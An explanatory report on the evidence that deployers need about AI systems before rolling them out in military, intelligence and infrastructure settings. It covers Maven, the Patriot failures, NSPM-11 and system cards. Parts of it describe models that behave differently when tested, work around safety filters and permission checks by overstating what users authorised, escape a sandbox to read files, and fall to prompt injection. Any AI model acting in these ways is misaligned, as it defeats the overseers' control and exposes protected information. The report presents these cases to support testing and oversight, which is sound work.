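# Evidence that deployers need about AI system behaviour before wide rollout in security-sensitive settings

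## The deployer's decision and why ordinary software testing does not settle it

Before an organisation widely rolls out an AI system in intelligence work, military planning, cyber defence or critical infrastructure, it has to decide whether it knows enough about how the system behaves. These settings are security-sensitive because an adversary has reason to interfere, or a failure could harm national security or essential services. The organisation that puts the system to use and answers for the result is the deployer. Usually another organisation, the developer, trained the AI at the centre of the system, often with other customers in mind. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence treated the decision as a matter of degree, asking how much confidence in the machine is enough in the given circumstances. The commission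 also concluded that the methods agencies use to test older systems do not provide that confidence for AI.

### A model inside a system: Claude and Maven

In 2026 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude in the air war against Iran. Its staff accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) credits the two systems together with generating and ranking roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign totalled 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

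Anthropic was the developer here, and Central Command, under the Pentagon, was the deployer. Palantir was the integrator, the firm that connected Claude to the military's data and screens. Anthropic supplied a model, which is only the trained neural network. Central Command's officers used a system, which is the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters, permissions and users. The system is much larger than the model. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Separate computer-vision models find and label possible targets in its drone and satellite pictures.

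Accounts differ on what Claude did for Central Command. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command uses it to generate targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that makes no direct targeting recommendations and helps the operator work the other modules. A source quoted in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* said its main task was sifting and summarising intelligence reports. A deployer needs to know which account is right because each calls for different tests. A tool that summarises reports needs testing for omitted or invented facts, while a tool that ranks targets needs testing for whether it puts the wrong building at the top.

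A system can also fail when nothing is wrong with the model. Early in the war, a missile killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but a fence was built between them some time between 2013 and 2016. Defense One reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. CBS News could not verify whether Claude played any part in the strike. Either way, testing the model alone would not have revealed an outdated entry in a target database.

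Pentagon officials have since moved the Maven work from Anthropic's Claude to other companies' models because of a contract dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not because of a test result. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's research chief as saying in September that the Maven move had finished "months ago". A source close to Palantir called the swap simple in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but every model fails in its own characteristic ways, and operators who had learned where to double-check Claude had to start learning again. Although the platform kept its name, any earlier test results for its language model no longer described the one in use.

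Maven also shows how fast a system can spread. After a wide rollout, a system is ordinary equipment, no longer confined to a limited group under close watch as it is in a trial. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Use also became more intense, and a test plan based on a quiet month would have missed most of the increase. During the Iran campaign, peak daily traffic in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, rose by 4,425 per cent, according to Pentagon figures in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

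### An invented agency

The Pentagon gave Breaking Defense those usage figures but declined to give specific examples of what the use produced in the conflict, so the calculation here uses a hypothetical rollout. Suppose an intelligence agency plans to give 20,000 analysts an assistant that searches restricted documents and drafts reports. If each analyst gives it 30 tasks a day, it will handle 600,000 tasks a day.

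The invented agency worries most about leaks, in which the assistant shows material to a reader who is not cleared for it. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, described how an AI tool with access to every source in a system can write a summary that reveals the contents of sources the user isn't permitted to see. The agency sets its limit at fewer than 1 leak in 10,000 tasks, which still allows almost 60 leaks a day at 600,000 daily tasks.

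### What a wide rollout changes

Suppose the agency begins with a trial of 50 analysts, who give the assistant 1,500 tasks a day. If the true leak rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, they will see about one leak a week, with a fair chance of none in the first week. When all 20,000 use the assistant, there will be 60 leaks a day at the same leak rate.

Wider use also exposes the system to more unusual inputs. For example, it might retrieve a scanned cable with its classification marking cropped off in answer to a request from an analyst who lost a clearance that morning. If that combination occurs once in a million tasks, the 50 analysts in the trial would encounter it about once in two years, while the full workforce would encounter it every 40 hours.

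Wide rollout also gives attackers more to gain. An assistant that 20,000 people use to search an agency's archive is worth far more effort to attack than a trial tool, and it offers more accounts to steal and more incoming documents to tamper with. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Even if only one in a million ordinary documents would cause a leak, that rarity is no protection, because an attacker can write such a document and send it in.

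Then there are the shared errors. Twenty thousand analysts working by hand make many different mistakes, and colleagues catch some of them. Twenty thousand sessions of one assistant run on the same model with the same instructions, so a weakness in one session is a weakness in all of them. An analyst who checks a doubtful answer by asking a colleague's copy has checked very little. (Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the copies will not produce identical text. What they share is the tendency to go wrong in the same places.)

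### Rules that engineers can read

The invented agency's system contains two very different kinds of software. One is an access filter, which compares the marking on a document with the clearance of the person asking and blocks the document if the clearance is too low. An engineer can read the rule, and in a simple version with five markings and five clearances, a tester can try all 25 combinations. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, describes this kind of checking as reasonably effective for conventional software, because engineers can trace the explicit logic and verify what the program will do.

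The language model has no comparable set of written rules to trace. Training adjusted its numerical parameters, as many as trillions of them in the largest networks, until its outputs were mostly right, and its behaviour depends on how all those parameters work together. An engineer can print every parameter and still not know how the model will respond to a new request. Testers cannot try every case either, because there is no practical limit to the requests people can make in ordinary language.

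Suppose an analyst with a high clearance asks for a draft that a partner agency can read. The model leaves out the title and marking of a secret report but writes that a shipment will leave on Thursday, which appears only in that report. The access filter has worked correctly, because the analyst is allowed to see the report. The leak is in the draft's wording, which no line of code governs, so the agency can only observe the model on some inputs and infer how it will behave on the rest.

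### Two Patriot failures

A system with readable rules can still be unsafe. The Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, ran on explicit rules and failed badly in two wars.

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, traces the failure to a timing error. After the radar first detected a missile, the battery's computer predicted where the missile would be next and examined only that patch of sky. The prediction depended on the time since the computer started, which its clock counted in tenths of a second. Converting this count for the calculation lost a little precision because the computer's registers held only 24 bits, and the loss grew as the machine ran. After 100 hours the error was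 about a third of a second, roughly one part in a million, which moved the patch of sky by 687 metres.

The Patriot's designers expected a mobile battery to run for a few hours in one place, but the one at Dhahran stayed in place and ran for over 100 hours. Its software had a clock error that moved the search area by 7 metres after one hour, too little to matter much. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, but the battery at Dhahran still had the error on 25 February.

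Two weeks before the strike, Israeli forces had sent the US Army data showing a 20 per cent shift in the Patriot's search area after 8 hours of running. The shift grew in proportion to time, and the system would lose its target at 50 per cent, so simple arithmetic gives a safe limit of about 20 hours. Army officials wrote a correction but never worked out that limit, because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries so long. They warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Restarting the system would have cleared the error in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software had to reach every Patriot site during a war, and it arrived at Dhahran the day after the strike.

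In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The scale of the operation was a major cause. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, so batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very improbable misidentification was likely to happen at least once. By comparison, the batteries engaged enemy missiles nine times. They worked largely automatically, under a procedure suited to heavy missile attack, and the Army had trained the crews to trust the software.

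The battery that shot down the Tornado followed its rules. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the British inquiry had found that the battery mistook the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars. Contributory factors included the wide criteria for such missiles in the Patriot's programming and a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigators also found that the crew had followed existing procedures when they fired. There had again been a warning, since military identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board remained "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair.

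Explicit rules did not prevent these failures, but they did let the Army find the 1991 fault afterwards. GAO's auditors read the program, repeated the calculation and could say when the battery would stop tracking targets. If the hypothetical agency's assistant leaks a secret, its engineers will have no equivalent line of code to read, and they may not be able to say which other requests would produce the same leak.

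### Evidence and the four questions

For a deployer, evidence is an observation that should change a decision. The Israeli data meets this standard because it should have changed how long the crews ran their batteries. A demonstration is not evidence if the system would be released whatever the result, and neither is a test score that nobody has tied to a decision.

People disagree about how strong the evidence has to be. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as CNAS quotes it, holds that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning systems that do not quite pursue the intended goals. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military AI should meet the risk thresholds that already govern nuclear and other safety-critical systems, and that talk of an arms race does not justify looser ones. They also reject average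 human performance as the standard, because AI fails in ways that people do not. Official requirements settle only part of this dispute over where to set the limit. Measurement is needed either way, because a commander who accepts more risk for the sake of speed still has to know roughly how much risk that is.

For the invented agency the decision comes down to four questions, and good evidence on one may be worth nothing on another.

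- Can the system do the work? Experienced analysts have to judge its searches and drafts on realistic tasks. A few hundred tasks may show that the drafts are useful, but they cannot show that leaks are rarer than 1 in 10,000.
- How often does it fail? This takes a count over a great many tasks, in the mix that analysts really bring, with someone checking each result for a leak.
- Can an adversary make it fail? Skilled people have to try. A low failure rate in ordinary use does not answer this, because an attacker chooses the input.
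- Does it behave in use as it did in tests? Only a comparison between the two can show this, and the agency has to keep making it after release.

Behaviour in use can diverge from test results because conditions change, as at Dhahran, or because someone replaces a component, as in Maven. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Misalignment, a model's pursuit of something other than what its developer or deployer intended, can go undetected as long as the tests resemble the training. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent on a series of obstacle courses to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. The invented agency's assistant could similarly have learned to withhold documents with a marking at the top of the page, rather than documents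 the reader is not cleared to see. It would pass every test that used properly marked files, but would release a restricted document if the scan had cut off the top of the page.

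## Turning an intended use into claims that can be tested

Measuring how often a system fails requires first deciding what the system is for, what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many. The deployer should make those decisions, because the developer does not know who reads the invented agency's reports or what happens to an informant if the wrong person reads one.

### From a use to a claim

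Testers first need a description of the use that specifies who will give the system tasks, which documents it can open, what it can do without approval, and who will read the results. "An assistant for analysts" is too vague. In the agency's case, the readers matter most because some drafts go to partner governments.

The harm a weakness causes depends on how the system is used. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of invented facts. A general-purpose model might make up a historical event, while a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy. A system with permission to act might pay out the wrong refund.

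Next the agency lists what could go wrong, and for whom. Singapore AISI suggests asking what each safeguard leaves uncovered and what would follow if it failed. At the agency, a search might miss a report, and a commander might act without it. A draft might present a guess about someone as a fact. A leak might expose the person who supplied the information. The assistant might also refuse documents to analysts who are entitled to see them. That last harm is easy to leave out, but a system that refused every request would get full marks on a test for leaks alone.

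Then the agency ranks the harms. It does better to rank them by severity alone than by the usual combination of severity and likelihood, because likelihood is mostly a guess until the tests estimate it, which is their purpose. The agency should use its guesses only to divide up the testers' time.

Each serious harm then needs a claim that a test result could show to be false. "Fewer than 1 task in 10,000 shows a reader material that the reader is not cleared for" is close to testable, while "The assistant protects classified information" is not. Some words in the first claim still need definitions. If a task is a single request and an analyst makes ten requests per report, 1 leak in 10,000 tasks means about 1 in every 1,000 reports. A paraphrase has to count as a leak, or the draft that revealed Thursday's shipment would pass. Someone also has to decide whether a leak occurred, for instance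 two security officers who can see the original documents and their markings.

Finally, before any test begins, the agency sets a measure (what the testers will count), a limit (the worst result the agency will accept) and a stopping rule (when testing ends and which results end it early) for each claim.

The table does this for the invented agency. All its figures are invented too.

| Claim | Measure | Limit | Stopping rule |
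|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts are good enough to use | Senior analysts count drafts with a serious error or omission, without knowing whether a person or the assistant wrote them | No more than in drafts by analysts working without the assistant | End after 400 pairs of drafts |
| Leaks are rare in ordinary use | Leaks per 10,000 tasks, with a separate count for drafts that leave the agency | Fewer than 1 in each count | End after a number of tasks fixed in advance, with no extra tasks after a bad result |
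| The assistant never identifies a human source to an uncleared reader | Cases that turn up in any test, whatever its purpose | None | The first case halts the rollout until engineers repair the fault and testers start again |
| Planted documents do not cause leaks | Attack success rate | Fewer than 1 in 100 attacks | End after 60 working days of attacks by skilled people |
| Staff can catch a fault and stop the system | Time from a staged leak to shutdown for all 20,000 users | 15 minutes | End after ten drills; one miss is a failure |

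Writing the table also shows how much work the claims will take to test. The second row alone commits the agency to checking tens of thousands of tasks by hand or with tools it trusts, and it is better to learn that before promising a release date.

### Two ways to set a limit

Some failures are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to identify these and, if testing turns up even one case, to have it fixed and test again until the problem is gone. The agency treats the exposure of a human source this way because it can lead to a death, which no number of good drafts can offset. A limit of zero is also harder to relax under pressure to release, because a manager can much more easily argue that 1.2 leaks in 10,000 is close enough to 1 than that one exposed source is close enough to none.

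A test may find no failures only because it was too easy. Testers who try 100 tasks involving human sources will probably find fewer failures than testers who try 10,000, so the rule favours teams that test less unless it also specifies how thoroughly they must search. Retests need fresh cases, because if engineers respond to an exposed name by blocking only that name, the system will pass the old test and still expose others. The list of intolerable failures also has to stay short, since a deployer that puts every fault on it will either release nothing or stop taking the list seriously.

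For failures that already happen without AI, a comparison often makes more sense. Singapore AISI suggests comparing a system with its earlier versions, with people doing the same work, or with similar systems in the same field. Comparison is useful here because, if the agency turns the assistant down, it keeps its present process and whatever that process already leaks.

The Pentagon makes a similar argument about its own handling of secrets. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the department announced a trial of AI for managing classification in October 2026. The memo behind the trial blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction" and calls them a danger to the department's mission. The memo may well be right, but comparing AI with those procedures requires a numerical measure of the dysfunction.

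The analysts' own leak rate is hard to measure accurately because the agency knows only about the leaks that somebody noticed, whereas its testers will check the assistant's drafts line by line. The assistant could therefore look worse than the analysts even if both leaked equally often. To correct for this, reviewers would have to check a sample of human drafts by the same method, mixed in with the assistant's.

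An assistant that leaks at the same rate per report as human analysts may still do more harm. If it lets analysts write three times as many reports, the same rate produces three times as many leaks. Comparing the assistant with a human average also doesn't show whether thousands of sessions will all mishandle the same document at about the same time.

Comparing a new version with an earlier one takes less work, because the agency can run the same tests on both, but small declines can add up over successive versions. Suppose the agency accepts any new version whose leak rate is no more than 5 per cent higher than the last one's, because so small a difference could be chance. After ten such versions, the leak rate could be 63 per cent higher. The agency would catch this if it also compared each new version with the first approved one.

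Whatever the source of a limit, the agency should convert it into a daily count and check whether it could handle that many leaks. The agency's limit allows almost 60 a day. If each leak takes one officer two days to investigate, that would occupy about 120 officers full time. An agency with 20 officers could handle 10 leaks a day, which implies a limit of 1 in 60,000.

### What Memorandum 11 requires

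An American agency of this kind would also have to follow *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It covers the Department of War (the Pentagon), the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems. These agencies must make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

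The memorandum also demands rigorous testing, which matters because a design can fail. The testing must cover confidentiality, among other things, and that includes the agency's claims about leaks. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The memorandum defines the four required properties without numbers, and each definition contains a phrase the deployer has to fill in.

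**Reliability** is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". For the agency, "as required" means without a leak, and the "given conditions" are the ordinary mix of tasks, so the measure is the leak rate in the second row of the table. A rate measured on weekday requests in English would not show that the system is reliable for a night shift working from translated intercepts.

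**Robustness** is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances outside the intended ones. The agency can repeat the same tasks with damaged inputs and measure the leak rate again. It might crop the markings off scanned pages, mix two languages in one file or cut the connection to an archive halfway through a search. It should report how much the leak rate rises for each kind of damage. Tests with planted documents also belong under robustness, although the definition does not mention adversaries.

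**Steerability** is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. No row of the table covers it, so the agency would have to add one. It could issue a new instruction, such as never mentioning a certain operation in a draft, then count how many of the next 1,000 relevant drafts comply and check whether other work gets worse. The count is only a proxy for steerability as defined, because it measures outward behaviour, and a model might follow the instruction in every test for reasons that would not hold elsewhere.

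**Controllability** is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. The shutdown drills in the last row measure this. At 600,000 tasks a day, spread evenly, the assistant handles 25,000 an hour. If a bad update raised the leak rate to 1 in 100 tasks, there would be 250 leaks for each hour of delay. Even if the assistant were shut down in 15 minutes, there would be about 60 leaks, as many as the agency's limit allows in a full day.

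### The missing documents

The White House ordered other officials to supply some of the detail:

- **A governance policy.** The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy for AI in national security systems.
- **A test range.** By the same date, White House officials and several agencies were to write a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range for national security uses. The deadline applied to the plan, and the range itself depends on funding.
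- **Standard test methods.** The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluation. White House officials review them before publication, which is to happen only "where appropriate".

None of the three appears to be public as of early December 2026. This suggests that the governance policy and the range are delayed, though agencies may be circulating drafts. It is weaker evidence of delay for the test methods, because the memorandum allows for classified versions, which could already be finished and in use. A deployer without access to the methods still has to write its own. ISOO's *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), a notice from the office that oversees the government's classification system, observed in March that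 agencies often adopt AI faster than officials can develop guidance for it.

The missing documents will matter to companies as well. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become terms in government contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). A developer that has signed a contract requiring "robustness" will want to know which test determines whether it has met that requirement.

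### The argument over the memorandum

The administration's case for the new memorandum is mostly about speed and independence from suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* says the Biden-era memorandum that the new one replaces burdened adoption and left the military dependent on single vendors.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, gives a fuller defence in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations piece that also includes a separate assessment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Nguyen argues that because the government depends on models it did not build and cannot replace, it makes sense to buy from several companies, write assurance into the contracts and build its own means of testing. He reads the memorandum as requiring speed and safeguards together.

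The four-part standard is less precise than Nguyen says, since two agencies could both claim to meet it even if one's leak rate were a hundred times the other's. He also says that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. By that measure, the memorandum is unfinished until the verification methods exist.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the new memorandum lacks the framework that came with the old one. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), that framework banned some uses, marked others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing risk. Deployers therefore lose a framework that did part of the listing and ranking of harms for them and ruled out some uses before anyone needed to test them. The pending governance policy could restore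 some of this, because the White House wants it to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules include a high-impact category.

EPIC also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens too. An agency that copied the White House's wording into its list of people the assistant might harm could leave out a foreign resident of Chicago about whom the assistant invents an accusation.

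The criticisms from the two Council fellows concern authority more than testing. Nguyen notes that the memorandum leaves open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what a lawful use is. He wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law. Horowitz finds more continuity with the Biden policy than the White House's language suggests and welcomes the emphasis on accountable commanders, but he doubts whether this administration will carry out what it has written. No test can settle that, but an inspector at least has something to check if a limit is put in writing before the tests.

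### Rules for other deployers

Civilian agencies have more concrete rules. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, excludes AI in national security systems, so it would not bind the invented agency's assistant. For other high-impact uses, agencies must test before deployment, monitor the system and maintain human oversight. The tests must simulate the outcomes expected in real use, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that agencies had 365 days to document compliance and must publicly disclose any waivers.

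OMB also requires a plan to stop using any high-impact system that performs below an appropriate level until the agency has fixed it. Memorandum 11 is less specific, referring to corrective action "as needed". The invented agency would do well to adopt OMB's civilian rule and write down in advance the leak rate in live use at which it would switch the assistant off.

The UK Ministry of Defence's principal framework for adopting AI, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), has a wider moral scope than Memorandum 11. It sets five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Only reliability is also among Memorandum 11's four properties. A British deployer starting from these principles would have to ask early on how the system affects people, including those who never use it, while an American deployer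 could define all four properties without raising that question.

For critical infrastructure, the closest text is the December 2025 guidance from American, Australian and other allied cyber agencies on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes, such as pumps and turbines. The guidance asks operators to examine whether AI is justified for a particular use, and to keep oversight and fail-safe arrangements around it. Fail-safes matter in this setting because a wrong valve command at a water works can cause damage before anyone reads a log. A limit stated as an average over 10,000 commands would serve the operator poorly if a single command could burst a water main.

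### How the step goes wrong

The most common temptation is to choose the limit after seeing the result. Suppose the agency's testers check 50,000 tasks and find 8 leaks, a rate of 1.6 in 10,000. Someone then objects that 4 of the leaks came from requests no real analyst would make. Without them the rate is 0.8 in 10,000, and the assistant passes. The objection may be correct, but nobody would have raised it if the first count had been under the limit, and nobody rechecked the other 49,992 tasks for missed leaks. The agency should decide which requests count as realistic before it knows which ones caused leaks.

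A missing stopping rule can also make the test misleading, in a way that is harder to notice. If the true leak rate is 2 in 10,000 tasks, twice the limit, and the agency accepts any run of 10,000 tasks without a leak, the assistant has about a 14 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the team responds to each failure with a small adjustment that does not lower the leak rate and then tries again, the chance of at least one clean run in five attempts is about 52 per cent. A report on the clean run alone would be accurate in every detail, but it would lead the agency to accept an assistant that leaks at twice the limit.

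An average can also meet the limit while the cases that matter most do not. Suppose 1 per cent of the agency's tasks, or 6,000 a day, are drafts for foreign partners, and 1 in 200 of these drafts leaks, making 30 leaks a day. If the other 594,000 tasks leak at a rate of 0.4 in 10,000, they add about 24 more. The overall rate is then 0.9 in 10,000, which is inside the limit, but the drafts for foreign partners leak at 50 times the permitted rate. The separate count in the table's second row guards against this, and Singapore AISI likewise recommends breaking results down by category instead of relying on a single pass mark.

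Counting leaks separately still gives each one equal weight, whether an uncleared reader sees a canteen rota or an informant's name. The agency therefore gave human sources their own row.

The last mistake is to make the claim about the model alone, rather than the whole system. A developer might show that its model almost never reveals text it has been told to protect, but the agency's clearance list might update only at midnight. An analyst who lost a clearance that morning could then spend the day reading secret reports through the assistant, even though the model followed every instruction correctly. OMB's rules apply to the functions that rely on AI and not to the whole information system around them, so a reviewer who read them narrowly could make this mistake and leave the clearance list out of the tests.

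## Checking what the developer supplies and where the model came from

Before running its own tests, the agency can read about the developer's. The main document is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what went wrong. Despite the name, a system card mostly covers the model alone or inside the developer's own products, without the agency's archive, filters or clearance list.

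### Reading a card

Suppose the agency chose Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release is more than 200 pages long and covers two products with the same weights (the parameters that training adjusted). Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted organisations, has looser safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and notes which product it used for each.

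| Result | What Anthropic tested | Safeguards | Does it carry over to the agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Fable 5.1 in coding, tool use, computer use and web browsing | A filter can hand a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 | Only if the agency runs the same filter and the same fallback model |
| Malicious coding requests | 61 requests, ten times each; the model refused 90.3 per cent | Production safeguards off | Barely; the examples are malware and similar, not files above the user's clearance |
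| Malicious computer use | 112 tasks; the model refused 85.7 per cent | Production safeguards off | In part, and some refusals would count against it |
| Factual questions | Mythos 5.1 answering from memory; it gave more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5 | Fable's extra safeguards off | Weakly; the assistant works from documents |
| Conduct in trial use | Mythos 5.1 doing real work inside Anthropic | Anthropic's own monitoring | As a warning, not as a rate |
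| Catastrophic risk | Help with weapons, automated AI research, misalignment | Varies by test | No; a leak is a different kind of harm |

The injection result applies to a filter and two models working together. If the agency ran Fable 5.1 alone on a closed network, that would be a different system, and its score is unknown. If the agency kept the fallback to the second model, its analysts might trigger it often. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, it said that such switches occurred in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, but the agency's analysts read about weapons programmes much more than the average user does.

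One of the three categories in the computer-use row is surveillance and unauthorised data collection. Some surveillance is lawful work for an intelligence agency, so a refusal that Anthropic scores as a success could be a failure for the agency.

The result from trial use looks most like the number the agency wants, but it measures something different. Anthropic's monitors caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. The agency's limit for leaks is also 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. But a completion is one stretch of output, and a task can take many. At 20 completions per task, a rate of 0.01 per cent would affect about 1 task in 500. The count also leaves out anything the monitors missed, and getting round a permission check does not always cause a leak. The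 agency should treat these cases as known faults to reproduce in its own tests.

The same applies to an incident that one of Anthropic's outside testers observed. The model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but an agency whose main concern is keeping files from unauthorized readers might rate it higher.

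OpenAI's launch material shows why a perfect score also needs careful reading. One test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added to it the fair caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

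Deployers can sometimes use a card to rule a model out more easily than to approve one. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model a score of 97.13% against instructions hidden in outside content. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about 1 in 35 succeeded, nearly three times the agency's limit of 1 in 100. The agency's own filters might bring the rate within that limit, but the agency would have to show that they do.

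General ability scores are the least reliable guide to how a model will perform a specific task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 66.1 per cent on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. The agency cannot tell from that score how the model handles a half-translated intercept. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that approval should attach to a specific use because ability varies so much between similar tasks. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to get a complex managerial one right.

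Cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later the company corrected figures in three sections that used the name Mythos instead of Fable. Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its replacement on 9 November, ten weeks into the agency's paperwork. Developers may also update a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate card for an October update to two models that kept their names.

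The newest cards keep the same general structure. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers topics including internal use, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). This rating, the highest on OpenAI's scale, concerns the damage the model's skills could do. It doesn't measure the leak rate, but it should affect which of the agency's networks and tools the assistant can reach.

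### What to ask for beyond the card

Much of what the agency needs is in the developer's files, not in the card. The agency should ask for the following before it signs, while it still has some leverage.

- The exact version, meaning an identifier for the weights together with the filters, built-in instructions and any fallback model. "Fable 5.1" is a product name and does not settle all of these.
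- Any training changes for government customers. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it described them as refusing less when they handle classified information. That may be just what an agency wants, but the refusal rates in a public card then describe a different model.
- Known failures, with the transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a longer companion to its cards, has public redactions, and a government customer can ask to see what is under them.
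- Reports from outside testers in full, including what access they had and which version they tested. OpenAI included sections on alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, in the Astra card, but a section in the developer's card is not the tester's own report.
- Notice of updates, with the old version kept running until the agency has repeated its tests.
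- Logs of which documents the model opened, which filters acted and which model answered. The agency also has to settle who keeps them. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on models of the Mythos class. For restricted documents, the location of that store matters as much as the number of days.

A developer may refuse to provide some of this for commercial or security reasons. The agency can then do more of its own testing or narrow the use, but it should record the gap instead of assuming that the missing answer would have been satisfactory.

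### Whether the safeguards are enough

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. For each risk, a strong framework would name a measurable sign of danger and a measurable level of protection that must be in place once that sign appears, and explain why that protection keeps the remaining risk below a stated limit.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Developers also tended to promise to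 develop safeguards later instead of specifying them, so an outsider could not judge whether the safeguards would be adequate.

The scores reflect whether Stelling and colleagues found a written commitment, not how good it was, and a developer may do more or less than it has promised. The immaturity of the field does not fully explain the gap, because a company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

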